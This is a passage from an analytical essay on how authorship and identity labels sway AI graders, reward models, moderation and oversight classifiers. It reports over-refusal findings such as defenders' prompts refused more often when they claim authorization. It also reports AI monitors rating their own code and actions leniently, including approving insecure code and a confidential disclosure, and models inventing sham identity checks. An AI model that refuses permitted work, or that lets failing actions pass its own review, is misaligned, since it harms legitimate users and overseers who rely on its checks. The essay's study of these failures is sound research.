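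Hiding the names didn't prevent this. The average difference was 1.24 places with the names hidden and 1.15 when Ansari and colleagues labeled each answer with the model that wrote it. The graders must have been responding mainly to something in the answers, such as their style, structure or medical opinions.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style as a factor by having ten models each choose 20 story elements from a list of 200 prewritten sentences. The same models then scored the selections. Without labels, self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each grader, and excluded two graders that barely distinguished between selections. Those two had given at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores. But when the prompt called a selection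 "your own" instead of the work of "another language model," its score rose by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, whether or not the label was true.

The two papers used different labels, which may explain why they seem to disagree. Ansari and colleagues gave the names of models, and a grader may not connect a name such as "GPT-5.6 Sol" with itself. The other paper used the label "your own", which clearly identifies the grader as the author. Labels like this are common when a model revises its own drafts, and an AI monitor that checks its own actions is in a similar position. In a second test, on research proposals, the label "your own" raised overall scores by 0.20 on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12, so the direction of the effect can depend on what the grader is asked to score.

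Graders differ in how they score text from their own developers' models. In Popov's second experiment, which used neutral filenames, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon scored such text higher than expected, by 0.34 and 0.55 points, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored it 0.28 points lower than expected. A fixed correction for self-preference would therefore make some graders worse. It is simpler to choose graders from developers whose models aren't among the candidates, or to average scores across graders from several developers.

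### What blind review can remove

Academic journals and conferences have long debated whether reviewers should know who wrote a paper. In a 2017 experiment at the computer science conference WSDM, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin assigned each paper to two reviewers who could see the authors' names and two who couldn't. Reviewers who saw the names were more favorable to famous authors and to authors from top universities and companies. Popov describes a 2022 experiment by Huber and colleagues in which reviewers rated the same economics paper as more original, more relevant and better written when it carried a Nobel laureate's name.

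LLM reviewers respond to similar information. According to Popov, Rospocher (2026) found that an author's citation record and their institution's standing affect the scores language models give scientific papers. This is a practical concern because leading economics journals began using an AI tool in 2026 to check submissions before publication.

Removing names is easy, and it prevents label effects because the grader never sees the label. An operator also has to remove filenames, document properties and phrases such as "your own draft." Blinding does much less to prevent effects from writing style. A human reviewer may occasionally guess who wrote a paper, but all eight medical graders favored their own answers even with every name removed. Rewriting all the answers in one style could help, but it could also change their quality, and it wouldn't remove shared opinions about medicine.

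### When the author's expertise is evidence

Blinding has a cost if the author's identity carries information that the grader can't get from the text. Suppose two answers give different doses of a drug, exactly one is right, and the grader can't look up the dose. A pharmacist wrote one answer, and pharmacists get such questions right 80% of the time. The other is from an unknown source, and such sources are right 60% of the time. If the two make their mistakes independently, the probability that the pharmacist is the one who is right is

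(0.80 × 0.40) / (0.80 × 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.60) = 0.73.

A grader without the label could only guess, so the label would raise its accuracy from 50% to 73%. The label's relevance is evidential, because the correct dose is the same whoever states it, and the label becomes worthless once the grader can look up the dose. Strong evidence in the text can also outweigh the label. If careful reading favors the unknown source by five to one, the probability that the pharmacist is right falls to about 35%, and the grader should choose the unknown source's answer.

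Some of GPT-4o's 18-point shift toward experts may therefore have been reasonable, since the questions were factual and nothing in the prompt suggested that the labels were false. This doesn't apply to short stories, because everything that makes a story good is in its text. A grader that used authorship only as evidence about facts it couldn't check would respond more to labels on factual answers than on stories. But the "human" and "LLM" labels shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by about 5 points on factual answers and 16 on stories.

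Expertise is less useful to a reward model. During training, the answers it compares usually all come from the same language model, so information about the author can't help it choose between them. The only signs of expertise that vary are in the text, such as the phrase "As a board-certified cardiologist." A reward model that rewards such claims trains the language model to claim qualifications it doesn't have. Developers can use expertise more safely when they collect the reward model's training data, for example by having pharmacists choose between answers about drugs.

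### Serving the person who asked

Information about the user, however, can change which answer is better. A ten-year-old and a nurse who ask how vaccines work need different explanations. A standard reward model doesn't account for such differences unless they appear in the prompt. If 60% of users prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones, a single score favors short answers, and training pushes the model to give them to all users. The 40% then get the kind of answer they like less, even though the reward model has correctly learned what most people prefer.

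A *personalized reward model* takes information about the user as an extra input. In one common form,

P(user prefers A to B) = σ(r(A, user) − r(B, user)),

where σ turns the difference in scores into a probability. The information might be a stated preference, such as "keep it short," or a record of the user's earlier choices between answers. If it identified each user's preference perfectly, everyone in the example would get the length they wanted. If it were right only half the time, it would do worse than giving everyone short answers, which suits 60%.

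A user's group is often a poor guide to what that user wants. A reward model might infer from a prompt in African American English that the user wants an answer in the same dialect. The speakers who trusted the dialect chatbot less would then get the kind of answer they had rated lower. Mire and colleagues stress that preferences vary within the community and that speakers of the dialect should have a say in these decisions. A system can avoid guessing by asking users which style they want and letting them change it.

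Builders can test a personalized reward model with the same shuffled control that is used to test speaker information in moderation. They swap each user's history for another user's and measure how often the model still predicts the original user's choices. If accuracy hardly drops, the model has learned what people like in general, and there is no reason to collect the histories.

Personalization also needs a limit, because some people prefer answers that agree with them, and a reward model that learns this will train the language model to flatter them. The user's preferences should affect an answer's length, tone, language and level of detail, but not which dose it gives as correct or whether it reveals a partner's PIN. Personalizing answers this way doesn't require estimating the user's worth or reliability. A grader can adapt its standard to a nurse who asks a question without scoring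 an answer higher because a nurse wrote it.

### A label-swap test

The following test measures whether a grader's choices depend on labels. It needs only the grader, a spreadsheet and a few hundred pairs of answers.

1. Collect at least 200 pairs of answers to real prompts. Include close pairs, because a label can rarely change an easy verdict.
2. Choose two labels that could occur in practice, such as "written by a human expert in the field" and "generated by an unknown source." Put them where the real system would, whether that is the prompt, a filename or a profile field.
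3. Have the grader judge each pair twice, with the answers in the same order and the labels swapped. Set the grader's randomness to zero if the system allows it.
4. Count the pairs where the grader chose the expert-labeled answer both times (a), and the pairs where it chose the other answer both times (b). In all remaining pairs, the same answer won twice and the label made no difference.
5. With n pairs in total, calculate

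net shift = (a − b) / n and share changed = (a + b) / n.

Suppose that out of 200 pairs, the verdict followed the expert label in 30 and went against it in 12. The net shift is 9 percentage points, and the label swap changed 21% of verdicts. The margin of error for the net shift is roughly

2 × √(a + b) / n = 2 × √42 / 200 ≈ 6 points,

so the grader does seem to favor experts, but the true shift could be anywhere from about 3 to 15 points.

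A grader with some randomness will change a few verdicts even when the prompt stays the same. Grading the same version twice and counting the changed verdicts shows how often this happens. If 5% of verdicts change without a swap, about 16 of the 21 points are due to the label. Random changes are equally likely in both directions, so they add noise to the net shift but don't bias it.

When a grader or reward model gives scores, it helps to record how much each text's score changes between labels and to look at the full range of changes as well as the average. Sonnet's average of −0.10 would have hidden the effects of +0.75 and −0.56. Adding texts is more useful than repeating the test on the same ones, because even a hundred repetitions on four texts show little about how the labels would affect a fifth.

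The same procedure works for information about the user. The tester keeps both answers the same, changes the dialect of the prompt or the user's stated role, and compares the margin between the better and worse answers across versions. A native speaker should write or check the dialect versions. To test for self-preference, the tester can replace the grader's own answer with one of equal quality from another model, as Roytburg and colleagues did.

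A shift is an error if the text contains everything that should affect the verdict, as with a story or a proof the grader can check. If the label might be useful evidence, the builder also needs to compare the grader's accuracy with and without labels, using pairs with known right answers and true labels. If accuracy is higher with the labels, the operator has a reason to keep them, provided somebody other than the author supplies them.

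## Using identity in oversight classifiers when claims may be false

Authors can lie about who they are, and those with the most to gain from lying are often the ones a judge most needs to catch. Oversight classifiers face this problem constantly. For example, a security engineer who has found malware on a company's server might ask an AI model how it survives a restart. A criminal who wants to build similar malware might ask the same question, and both can say they work in security.

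### Why the classifier needs to know who is asking

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes classifiers that check Claude's inputs and outputs in real time and block prohibited activity such as writing malware. A classifier that receives only the text has to treat an engineer and a criminal the same way if they send the same request.

The threshold formula R/(R + L) shows why it will often refuse both. R is now the harm of refusing an honest user, and L is the harm of helping an attacker. If an operator considers L 1,000 times as large as R, the classifier should block any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of coming from an attacker. If one in 200 people who ask a certain question is an attacker, the chance is 0.5%, so the classifier should refuse all 200. But if the operator can identify a group in which only one in 5,000 is an attacker, the chance is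 0.02%, and the classifier should allow that group's requests.

Reading a request more carefully helps, but it can't distinguish between two people who send identical words. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on the same 141 biology prompts, ranging from benign to dual-use (useful for both research and harm). Refusal rates ran from 0.1% to 94.6%. The model that best separated the risk levels, Grok 4.20, ranked seventh by refusal rate, so some models could refuse less without missing more of the risky prompts.

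When someone asks a biology question, their identity is mostly evidence about what they will do with the answer. In a *penetration test*, where a company hires someone to break into its own systems, identity partly determines whether the act itself is harmful, because running the same commands without the owner's permission is a crime.

### Stated, inferred and verified identity

Anyone can claim a role in a prompt without proving it. *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026), a paper on false claims of identity, points out that a model can correctly reply that it has no way to check such a claim. But the paper also describes models that went on to invent an identity test, mark the user's answers and declare the user verified. The test was worthless because the model had chosen both the questions and the correct answers. The mistake didn't give users extra privileges. Conventional software keeps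 proof of identity outside the text, for example in a login session or a cryptographic key.

A system can also infer a person's role from their vocabulary, topics and habits. These are harder to fake than a one-sentence claim, particularly over weeks of activity. But this method misjudges honest people whose habits are unusual, and they may not know what the system has inferred about them.

A verified credential comes from a check outside the conversation, such as comparing a face with a passport or looking up a company in a public register. It can establish who somebody is and where they work, but not what they intend. For this reason, *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026), a paper on permissions for AI agents, objects to calling a user's intent "verified". A system that approves an action before it happens can only estimate the intent behind it. A credential therefore changes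 the odds that a request is safe, but a verified employee can still misuse the answer.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI verify users

Anthropic releases its strongest model in two versions. Its *System Card* (2026) for the September release describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as configurations of one model with different safeguards. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, follow the same pattern.

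Fable is the version for general use. In most Claude applications, Opus 4.8, an older model, answers cybersecurity questions that Fable's safeguards flag, and Opus 5 answers flagged biology questions, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Security teams and life scientists whose work these safeguards hinder can apply to separate verification programs. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three levels of access for security work.

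| Level | Work it covers | Who can apply | Maximum approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analyzing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Organizations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration tests and writing exploits | Organizations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorized tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organizations | 25 |

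Individual applicants need government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations also give a business registration number. For Red Team Access, a small testing firm without an established accreditation needs a registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. A LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough, and Anthropic prefers sources it can check independently, such as a certification directory. With these requirements, a false application takes more time and money than a false claim in a prompt.

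The text of a request still matters after approval. Every level prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with stated malicious intent. Anthropic also requires members, except organizations with an exemption, to let it retain data to monitor for misuse.

OpenAI's equivalent program is Daybreak. Its Blue level turns off the separate safeguards that screen security requests to general models, and its Red level gives access to models trained for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often models under three arrangements carried out requests for advanced work, such as building a chain of exploits.

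| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Turning off the outer safeguards hardly changed the result, because GPT-5.6 Sol itself refused nearly all of these requests. Verification therefore helps only if it affects every layer that can refuse. The test covered advanced requests, so Blue may make a much bigger difference to everyday defensive work. The test also measured only how often the models complied, not how well OpenAI chooses the people who get access.

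OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that it doesn't expect its checks to prevent all misuse. According to its troubleshooting guide for Daybreak, a technical fault in the verification process also led the company to remove access from some individual Blue accounts and ask their owners to apply again.

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open only to select institutions that have service agreements with the company. In describing the program, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

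### Guessing a user's age

OpenAI predicts which ChatGPT users are under 18. Its *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists signals including general topics of conversation, times of day the user is active, and how long the account has existed. The prediction can override the date of birth a user gave when signing up. Accounts that the system classifies as minors' get extra restrictions on topics such as graphic violence and sexual roleplay. An adult can remove these restrictions by sending a selfie or an official ID to Persona, an outside verification company.

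ChatGPT's age-detection system misclassifies both adults and minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in teen mode. In March 2026, The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the system had misclassified minors as adults in roughly 12% of cases. With about 100 million underage users a week, that would be about 12 million minors treated as adults.

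Even a small error rate among adults would affect more people than that. ChatGPT has over a billion weekly users, roughly 900 million of them adults. If the system misclassified 5% of those adults (an invented figure), 45 million would be in teen mode alongside 88 million minors, and about a third of the restricted accounts would belong to adults. Those adults have a reason to complain and a way to prove their age. A 15-year-old whom the system treats as an adult has little reason to correct it, so appeals will mostly reveal adults mistaken for minors.

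The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that none of its test accounts registered to adults switched to teen mode over many days, even after testers said they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. OpenAI's system may need a longer history, but this claim deserved more weight than most because an adult gains almost nothing by claiming to be 13, whereas teenagers gain access by claiming to be adults. Suppose 20% of minors mention being under 18 and 0.2% of adults say the same, perhaps as a joke or in a story. The claim multiplies the odds that the user is a minor by 100. If 10% of users are minors, it raises the probability to about 92%.

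### How a stated identity changes refusals

The companies' rules describe what a user's identity should change. Researchers have also tested the effect of simply mentioning an identity. These studies measure chatbot refusals, which may come from the model itself or from a separate classifier.

In an early study, *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) sent GPT-3.5 more than 225,000 requests. Each conversation opened with a short self-introduction by an invented user, followed by a request that the model sometimes refused. The model refused conservative-leaning political requests 44% of the time for conservative users and 76% for liberal users. It refused liberal-leaning requests 68% of the time for conservative users and 40% for liberal users. It also seemed to infer politics from football, treating fans of teams with more conservative fan bases more like conservatives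 (a correlation of 0.42). It refused fans of the Los Angeles Chargers unusually often.

When users asked for censored information, such as how to cheat on a test, GPT-3.5 refused women more often than men and Asian-American users more often than other ethnic groups. This finding is less certain than the political one because the gaps between groups may partly reflect details of particular introductions. ChatGPT wrote five introductions for each identity, and when Li and colleagues compared different sets for the same ethnic group, refusals of these requests differed significantly. In Haq and Saldías's 2026 test, open models refused users who claimed to be Black men more often, which suggests that demographic effects haven't disappeared.

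A user's profession should be more relevant than their football team, but stating it can backfire. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 prompts from a national competition in which American students defend computer networks against professional attackers. Every prompt came from a legitimate defender, but three models from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B) refused 12.2% of them overall.

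| Prompts | Refused |
|---|---|
| No mention of authorization | 11.6% |
| Mention of authorization, such as being on the defending team | 21.8% |
| The same prompts, rewritten without the mention | 13.7% |

Students may have mentioned their role more often when a request was sensitive, which would explain some of the difference between the first two rows. The rewritten prompts help rule this out because the tasks stayed the same. But the evidence is limited. Judging from the refusal rates, only about 5% of the 2,390 prompts mentioned authorization, so the rewriting changed the outcome for roughly ten prompts on balance. Campbell and colleagues also searched for keywords such as "authorized" and "training," which can appear in prompts that make no claim about the user.

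Models refused 50% of the prompts that combined a mention of authorization with words like "exploit," the highest refusal rate in the paper. Based on a calculation from the other percentages, this group appears to contain only ten prompts.

Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to associate claims of authorization with attempts to trick them. No one appears to have repeated the test on current models, but Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have met high refusal rates across leading models.

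### What a free claim is worth

Whether a model should be suspicious of a claim depends on who makes it. The evidence in a claim is the ratio

P(claim | genuine member) / P(claim | anyone else),

and the judge multiplies its earlier odds of membership by this number. Suppose 80% of genuine security professionals mention their job when they ask a sensitive question, and 5% of other people falsely mention one. The ratio is 80/5 = 16. If the odds were even before the claim, they are now 16 to 1, and the probability that the user is a professional is 16/17, or 94%.

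An operator who sees these figures may decide to answer anyone who makes the claim. Other people then have a reason to make it falsely. If 40% of them do, and 80% of professionals still make it, the ratio falls to 80/40 = 2 and the probability falls to 67%.

| Share of others who make the claim | Odds multiplied by | Probability, if half of users are members | Probability, if 1% of users are members |
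|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16 | 94% | 14% |
| 20% | 4 | 80% | 4% |
| 40% | 2 | 67% | 2% |
| 80% | 1 | 50% | 1% |

The last column shows that when members are rare, a claim of membership is weak evidence even if few outsiders lie. With 99 outsiders for every member, if 5% of outsiders falsely claim to be members, about six in seven of the people who make the claim are lying.

A judge that rewards claims of membership also penalizes genuine members who don't mention their job, including those who don't know they are supposed to. When 80% of members and 5% of others make the claim, silence lowers the probability of membership from 50% to 17%.

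The ratio can also fall below 1, which is a possible defense of the models that Campbell and colleagues tested. Genuine defenders mentioned authorization in only about 5% of their prompts. If attackers mention it more often than that, the claim is evidence against the user. The dataset contains no attackers, so it can't show whether they do. A builder needs both rates before deciding how a judge should respond to a claim.

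These numbers also go out of date. A claim that was informative when it brought no advantage may become uninformative once people learn that it gets them better treatment. The operator should keep checking a random sample of claims by other means, and give a type of claim less weight as more of the checked ones turn out to be false.

### Biographies and accounts that change hands

An identity claim in a profile biography is as easy to fake as one in a post. Biographies in the MultiPRIDE shared task on reclaimed slurs were only slightly informative, even though the users had no particular reason to lie. If a platform announced that it would spare posts with slurs when the user's biography mentions being gay, harassers could add that to theirs in seconds. Accuracy measured on old biographies would then overstate how well the rule works. A platform could give more weight to text that was in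 the profile long before the disputed post, but this only delays people who plan ahead, and it disadvantages anyone who has recently come out.

A conduct record is harder to fake because it takes months of acceptable behavior. But the record belongs to an account, which can be sold or stolen. Once a good record earns lenient treatment, people have a reason to trade in such accounts, and the lower the price, the less the record proves about the current user. Credentials have the same problem, because a passport check establishes only who opened the account, and someone else may be using it now.

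A few stolen accounts can send a large share of high-risk requests, because thieves use the accounts differently from their owners. Suppose 20 of 10,000 verified accounts are stolen, and each stolen account sends 200 high-risk requests a week while each of the others sends two. The stolen accounts are 0.2% of the total but send 4,000 of the 23,960 requests, or about 17%. An operator who assumed that verified owners sent 99.8% of these requests would be badly wrong. Sudden changes in an account's activity are therefore useful evidence of theft, even after verification.

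This is why OpenAI requires individual Daybreak members to sign in with a physical security key. The private key can't leave the device, so a stolen password isn't enough to use the account. A member who turns off the required protection can lose access and have to verify their identity again. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, people who don't comply can still use ChatGPT with standard access. Security keys make accounts harder to steal but don't stop approved users from lending or misusing them.

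New accounts have no record to steal, but some belong to people the platform has already banned. If 50 of 1,000 do, refusing every sensitive request from new accounts would stop those 50 but also block 950 people who have done nothing wrong. An operator can reduce this harm by restricting only the most dangerous functions and letting users verify themselves immediately instead of having to build up a record. Ordinary posts and questions from new accounts should get the same threshold as those from established accounts, unless the operator has measured a difference large enough to justify another one.

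### Whom verification leaves out

Credentials help screen out attackers because they are hard to get, but this also excludes many honest people. Anthropic's security program requires a paid plan, and individuals can't get beyond Defense Access however skilled they are. Daybreak rejects applicants whose verification shows they are under 18 and isn't available in every region. A new testing firm may have excellent staff but lack a year-old registration. Some people also don't want to give an AI company their passport, and data protection law limits what the company may do with it.

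Wider verification can also make anonymity look more suspicious. Suppose 30% of genuine defenders and 0.1% of attackers have a credential. Having one multiplies the odds of being a defender by 300. Lacking one is weak evidence, since 70% of defenders lack it too, and it lowers a 50% probability of being a defender to only 41%. If the program grows until 95% of defenders have a credential, lacking one lowers that probability from 50% to about 5%, so someone who stays anonymous for privacy now looks like a probable attacker, even though their behavior hasn't changed.

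An operator can limit the loss of privacy by asking for a credential only when a request is dangerous enough to need one, and by checking only the relevant fact. When Persona checks a user's age, for example, OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age estimate but not the ID or selfie, which Persona deletes within seven days. Users still have to trust Persona. According to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*, OpenAI called its approach "a privacy compromise for adults" but considered it worthwhile.

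Verification is a much worse fit for reclaimed slurs. A professional body can confirm that somebody is a certified penetration tester, but no equivalent body can confirm that somebody is gay. A platform that asked for proof would have to build a list of gay users, which could put them in danger if it leaked or a hostile government demanded it. Wrongly removing a post also does far less harm than helping somebody attack a power grid, so such an intrusive check is harder to justify.

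### When an AI judges its own actions

If the speaker is an AI agent, its operator can often confirm its identity from the system's logs. A different problem arises when a model checks its own actions. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as monitors of code and of actions such as sending email. In one setup, a model wrote code and then rated it in the same conversation. In the other, the model received the same code to review in a new conversation. Since the code was identical, any difference in the ratings came from how it was presented.

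The paper measured AUROC on code corrections that either passed or failed a set of tests. Here, AUROC is the chance that a monitor rates a randomly chosen passing correction above a randomly chosen failing one.

| Where the model rates its own code | AUROC | Pairs ranked wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| In a new conversation | 0.99 | 1 in 100 |
| In a later reply in the same conversation | 0.92 | 8 in 100 |
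| In the same reply that contains the code | 0.89 | 11 in 100 |

The monitors mostly became more lenient toward failing code, the code they most needed to catch. In one test, staying in the same conversation made a monitor five times as likely to approve insecure code. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the disclosure of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation but 0 when the disclosure appeared as its own earlier action. Large changes in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. Giving a model more room to reason didn't consistently help.

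Telling monitors who wrote the code had little effect. Khullar and colleagues showed monitors insecure code in a new conversation and said it was their own, said it was another model's, or gave no source. Average ratings usually varied by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale. Chae and colleagues also found that the label "your own" had only a modest effect, so an operator who just deleted the label would not remove the larger effect of the shared conversation.

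In the coding tests, that larger effect mostly disappeared when researchers inserted another model's code into the monitor's earlier reply. The bias therefore seems to depend on the model having written the code, as well as on where the code appears. This can mislead developers, who often test monitors on fixed examples by other authors. One monitor scored 0.99 on such examples but 0.89 on its own code in the same format. A developer who chose a threshold based on the first score would miss far more bad code than expected. The monitor needs testing on actions it has just produced, in the format the real system will use.

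The experiments used short, simple tasks and models from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the bias in an agent that works for days is unknown. The remedy takes so little effort that it is worth adopting anyway. The operator copies the action and the relevant history into a new conversation and asks for a verdict there.

This removes the effect of the shared conversation but not of shared knowledge. A model that doesn't know a function is unsafe will use it and then approve it, much as the medical graders favored their own answers even when every name was hidden. A monitor from another developer may have different blind spots, although two models trained on much the same text will share some.

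Hiding everything about the author would also remove facts the monitor needs. An agent that deletes a folder may be following its user's instructions or destroying their work, and the command looks the same in both cases. The monitor should therefore see the system's records of what the user asked for and what the agent has permission to do. If the agent writes "the user approved this," the monitor should treat the statement as unverified and look for the approval in the log.

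## Answering the moral and legal objections

A content judge can use accurate information about a speaker and still treat someone unjustly. Several philosophers hold this view, and some laws rest on a similar idea. But ignoring the information also harms people. In the invented example of a hundred people posting "What a faggy martyr," a text-only judge that removes every post silences 38 in-group authors who meant no harm, all of whom would be spared by a judge that knows each author's group. An operator who could avoid these mistakes needs a good reason to keep making them, especially when they mostly harm the people the rule against slurs is meant to protect.

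### Treating authors as individuals

*Statistical discrimination* means treating someone differently because of a generalization about a group they belong to. The usual objection is that everyone has a right to be treated as an individual. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen examines this right in *We Are All Different* (2011). If the right ruled out all generalizations, nobody could respect it, because evidence about individuals also depends on generalizations. A moderator who expects trouble from an account with nine violations is generalizing from how such accounts usually behave.

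On a more workable reading, treating people as individuals means using all the relevant information reasonably available. A judge that knew an out-group author's group but ignored the thread would fail this test. It would score the performer's post at 0.80, or odds of four to one that the post is harmful. If the performer replied with thanks, and such replies are ten times as common after harmless posts as after harmful ones, the odds would fall to four to ten and the probability of harm to 29%. But a judge that ignored the author's group could also fail the test, since the group is relevant too.

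Benjamin Eidelson's *Treating People as Individuals* (2013) bases the right to be treated as an individual on respect for autonomy. On this account, a decision maker must give reasonable weight to evidence of how someone has shaped their own life and, when predicting their choices, respect their ability to choose differently from others in their group. An author's past posts are evidence of their choices in a way that ethnicity isn't. A decision maker can still consider group membership, but not in place of evidence about the person.

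This objection is strong against AI judges that guess intent from race, as some models did with jokes. It is weaker for reclaimed slurs, because a judge that checks whether a performer was mocking themselves isn't predicting anyone's choices.

### Believing what authors say about themselves

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), Miranda Fricker calls it *testimonial injustice* when prejudice about a speaker's identity leads a listener to give the speaker less credibility than they deserve. The book's main example is Tom Robinson, a Black man in the novel *To Kill a Mockingbird* who tells the truth to an all-white jury that doesn't believe him.

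Authors give testimony to content judges too. For example, they explain in an appeal that they were quoting a slur, or say in a post that they are using the slur about themselves. If a judge accepts such explanations less often from one group, members of that group lose their posts and a fair chance to defend them.

One reply is that an accurate estimate of credibility isn't a prejudice, and Fricker distinguishes testimonial injustice from innocent mistakes. A classifier has no hostility toward anyone, but it can learn from people who do, such as annotators whose racist beliefs affect how they rate African American English. An auditor can test for this by giving the judge the same true explanation in different dialects and comparing how often it accepts each version.

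Fricker's argument also counts against some text-only judges. A platform that ignores everything authors say about their identity will disregard honest testimony that is directly relevant to its own rule. Some claims will be false, so the platform should weigh them carefully, but ignoring them all treats honest authors like liars.

### When more is at stake

Defenders of *moral encroachment* think that the moral stakes can raise the amount of evidence needed to justify a belief about a person. Their standard example is based on a dinner that the historian John Hope Franklin hosted at a private club in Washington in 1995, where a white woman handed him a coat check and told him to fetch her coat. In the philosophers' version, most of the Black men at the club are attendants, so her guess that he is one has statistical support.

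Tamar Gendler draws a dilemma from the case in *On the Epistemic Costs of Implicit Bias* (2011). In a society where race predicts people's jobs, someone can either ignore the statistics and reason less accurately, or absorb them and make insulting assumptions about individuals. The builder of an AI judge faces a similar choice between hiding the author's group from the judge and letting the judge use it.

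Moral encroachment offers a way out, because it implies that the woman's belief was unjustified despite the statistics. Its defenders give different reasons:

- Rima Basu argues in *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs* (2019) that a belief can itself wrong someone, even if the believer never acts on it.
- In *Moral Encroachment* (2018), Sarah Moss proposes that people often have a moral duty to keep in mind that an individual may be an exception to a statistical pattern.
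- Renée Jorgensen Bolinger's *The Rational Impermissibility of Accepting (Some) Racial Generalizations* (2020) emphasizes how harm accumulates. One mistaken assumption may cost little, but the same people face it again and again.

Georgi Gardiner replies in *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment* (2018) that ordinary standards of evidence already explain what is wrong with such beliefs. Statistics about a club's staff can make it likely that a man works there without justifying the belief that he does. The woman also overlooked better evidence. Franklin later recalled that all the attendants wore uniforms, and he wasn't wearing one.

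An operator can take these concerns seriously without settling the dispute, because a judge's score is separate from the decision to act on it. If a wrongful removal (R) is four times as bad as a missed harmful post (L), the threshold for removal, R/(R + L), is 0.80. If repeated wrongful removals make another one nine times as bad as a missed harmful post, the threshold rises to 0.90. A post that scores 0.85 would then stay up instead of being removed, even though its score hasn't changed.

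Keeping the score accurate also helps the people moral encroachment is meant to protect. An auditor who refused to calculate error rates for African American English would never discover that a classifier mislabels it.

Moss's concern applies more directly to what happens after the verdict. A score of 0.80 means there is a 20% chance that the post is harmless, but a notice telling the author that they posted hate speech omits that uncertainty. When a post crosses the threshold only because of the author's group, the operator has good reason to have a person read the thread before acting.

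### When group evidence helps the speaker

These objections are mostly about casting suspicion on authors because of their group, so an operator might use group evidence only to clear authors. That protects in-group authors, but its effect on everyone else depends on the threshold. In the example of the hundred posts, the text-only score is 0.50, and knowing the author's group lowers it to 0.05 for in-group authors and raises it to 0.80 for out-group authors. The table compares the errors when the operator ignores the group, uses it only to lower scores, or uses it to both raise and lower them.

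| Threshold | Ignores the group | Only lowers scores | Lowers and raises scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 50 errors (all posts removed) | 14 errors | 14 errors |
| 0.6 | 50 errors (no posts removed) | 50 errors | 14 errors |

At a threshold of 0.4, clearing in-group authors makes no outsider worse off, because the twelve outsiders who meant no harm would have lost their posts anyway. At 0.6, a text-only judge would leave those twelve posts up, but a judge that uses group membership to raise or lower scores removes them. These twelve authors have a stronger complaint because group evidence counted against them. A judge that uses group membership only to lower scores avoids this, but it leaves up 48 harmful posts by outsiders.

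Even at 0.4, an outsider can object that someone else was allowed to post the same words. If the words include a slur that one author used about themselves, the operator can answer that the two authors did different things. The operator can't give that answer when the author's group is only evidence of whether the post is harmful. If a judge cleared a suspicious link because people of the author's religion seldom post scams, a harmless author of another religion could fairly ask why religion should decide.

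Extra credibility for one speaker can also directly harm others who compete with them. Fricker thinks excess credibility usually isn't testimonial injustice. José Medina disagrees in a 2011 paper on credibility excess, arguing that credibility is partly comparative. It is clearly comparative when an LLM grader chooses between two answers, since any undeserved advantage for the one labeled "expert" is a disadvantage for the other.

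### Group membership and conduct records

A conduct record avoids much of the objection to group evidence because it consists of the author's own acts. Authors are responsible for what they posted, and they can behave differently in the future.

A platform can design its penalties to encourage this. According to Meta's *Counting strikes*, strikes, or recorded violations, expire after one year on Facebook and Instagram. For most violations, Meta doesn't count a strike if the post is more than 90 days old when the company removes it. The first strike usually brings only a warning, according to Meta's *Restricting accounts*, and Meta's *Creating Opportunities to Remove Strikes through Policy Education* describes a short exercise that removes the strike.

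Turner (2025), in *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, reports that more than 7.1 million Facebook users became eligible for this exercise in three months, and that 80% of those who started it finished. The report doesn't give the share of eligible users who started, and finishing it doesn't prove that someone posts differently afterward.

It matters whether the operator uses the speaker's record to choose a penalty or to decide whether a post broke the rules. The Oversight Board's first case about a banned account involved a penalty. The account had posted threats against a journalist and an anti-gay slur aimed at politicians, according to the Board's *Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case*. It didn't have enough strikes for an automatic ban, but Meta's experts found a persistent pattern of violations and a safety risk, according to the Board's *Public Comments Portal*. Meta permanently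 disabled the account, and the Board upheld the decision.

Here Meta had already judged each post, and the record helped determine what should happen to the account. The Gazzetta judge used authors' records earlier, to decide whether to remove a comment. That is harder to justify, because someone who has broken the rules twenty times can still write a harmless comment.

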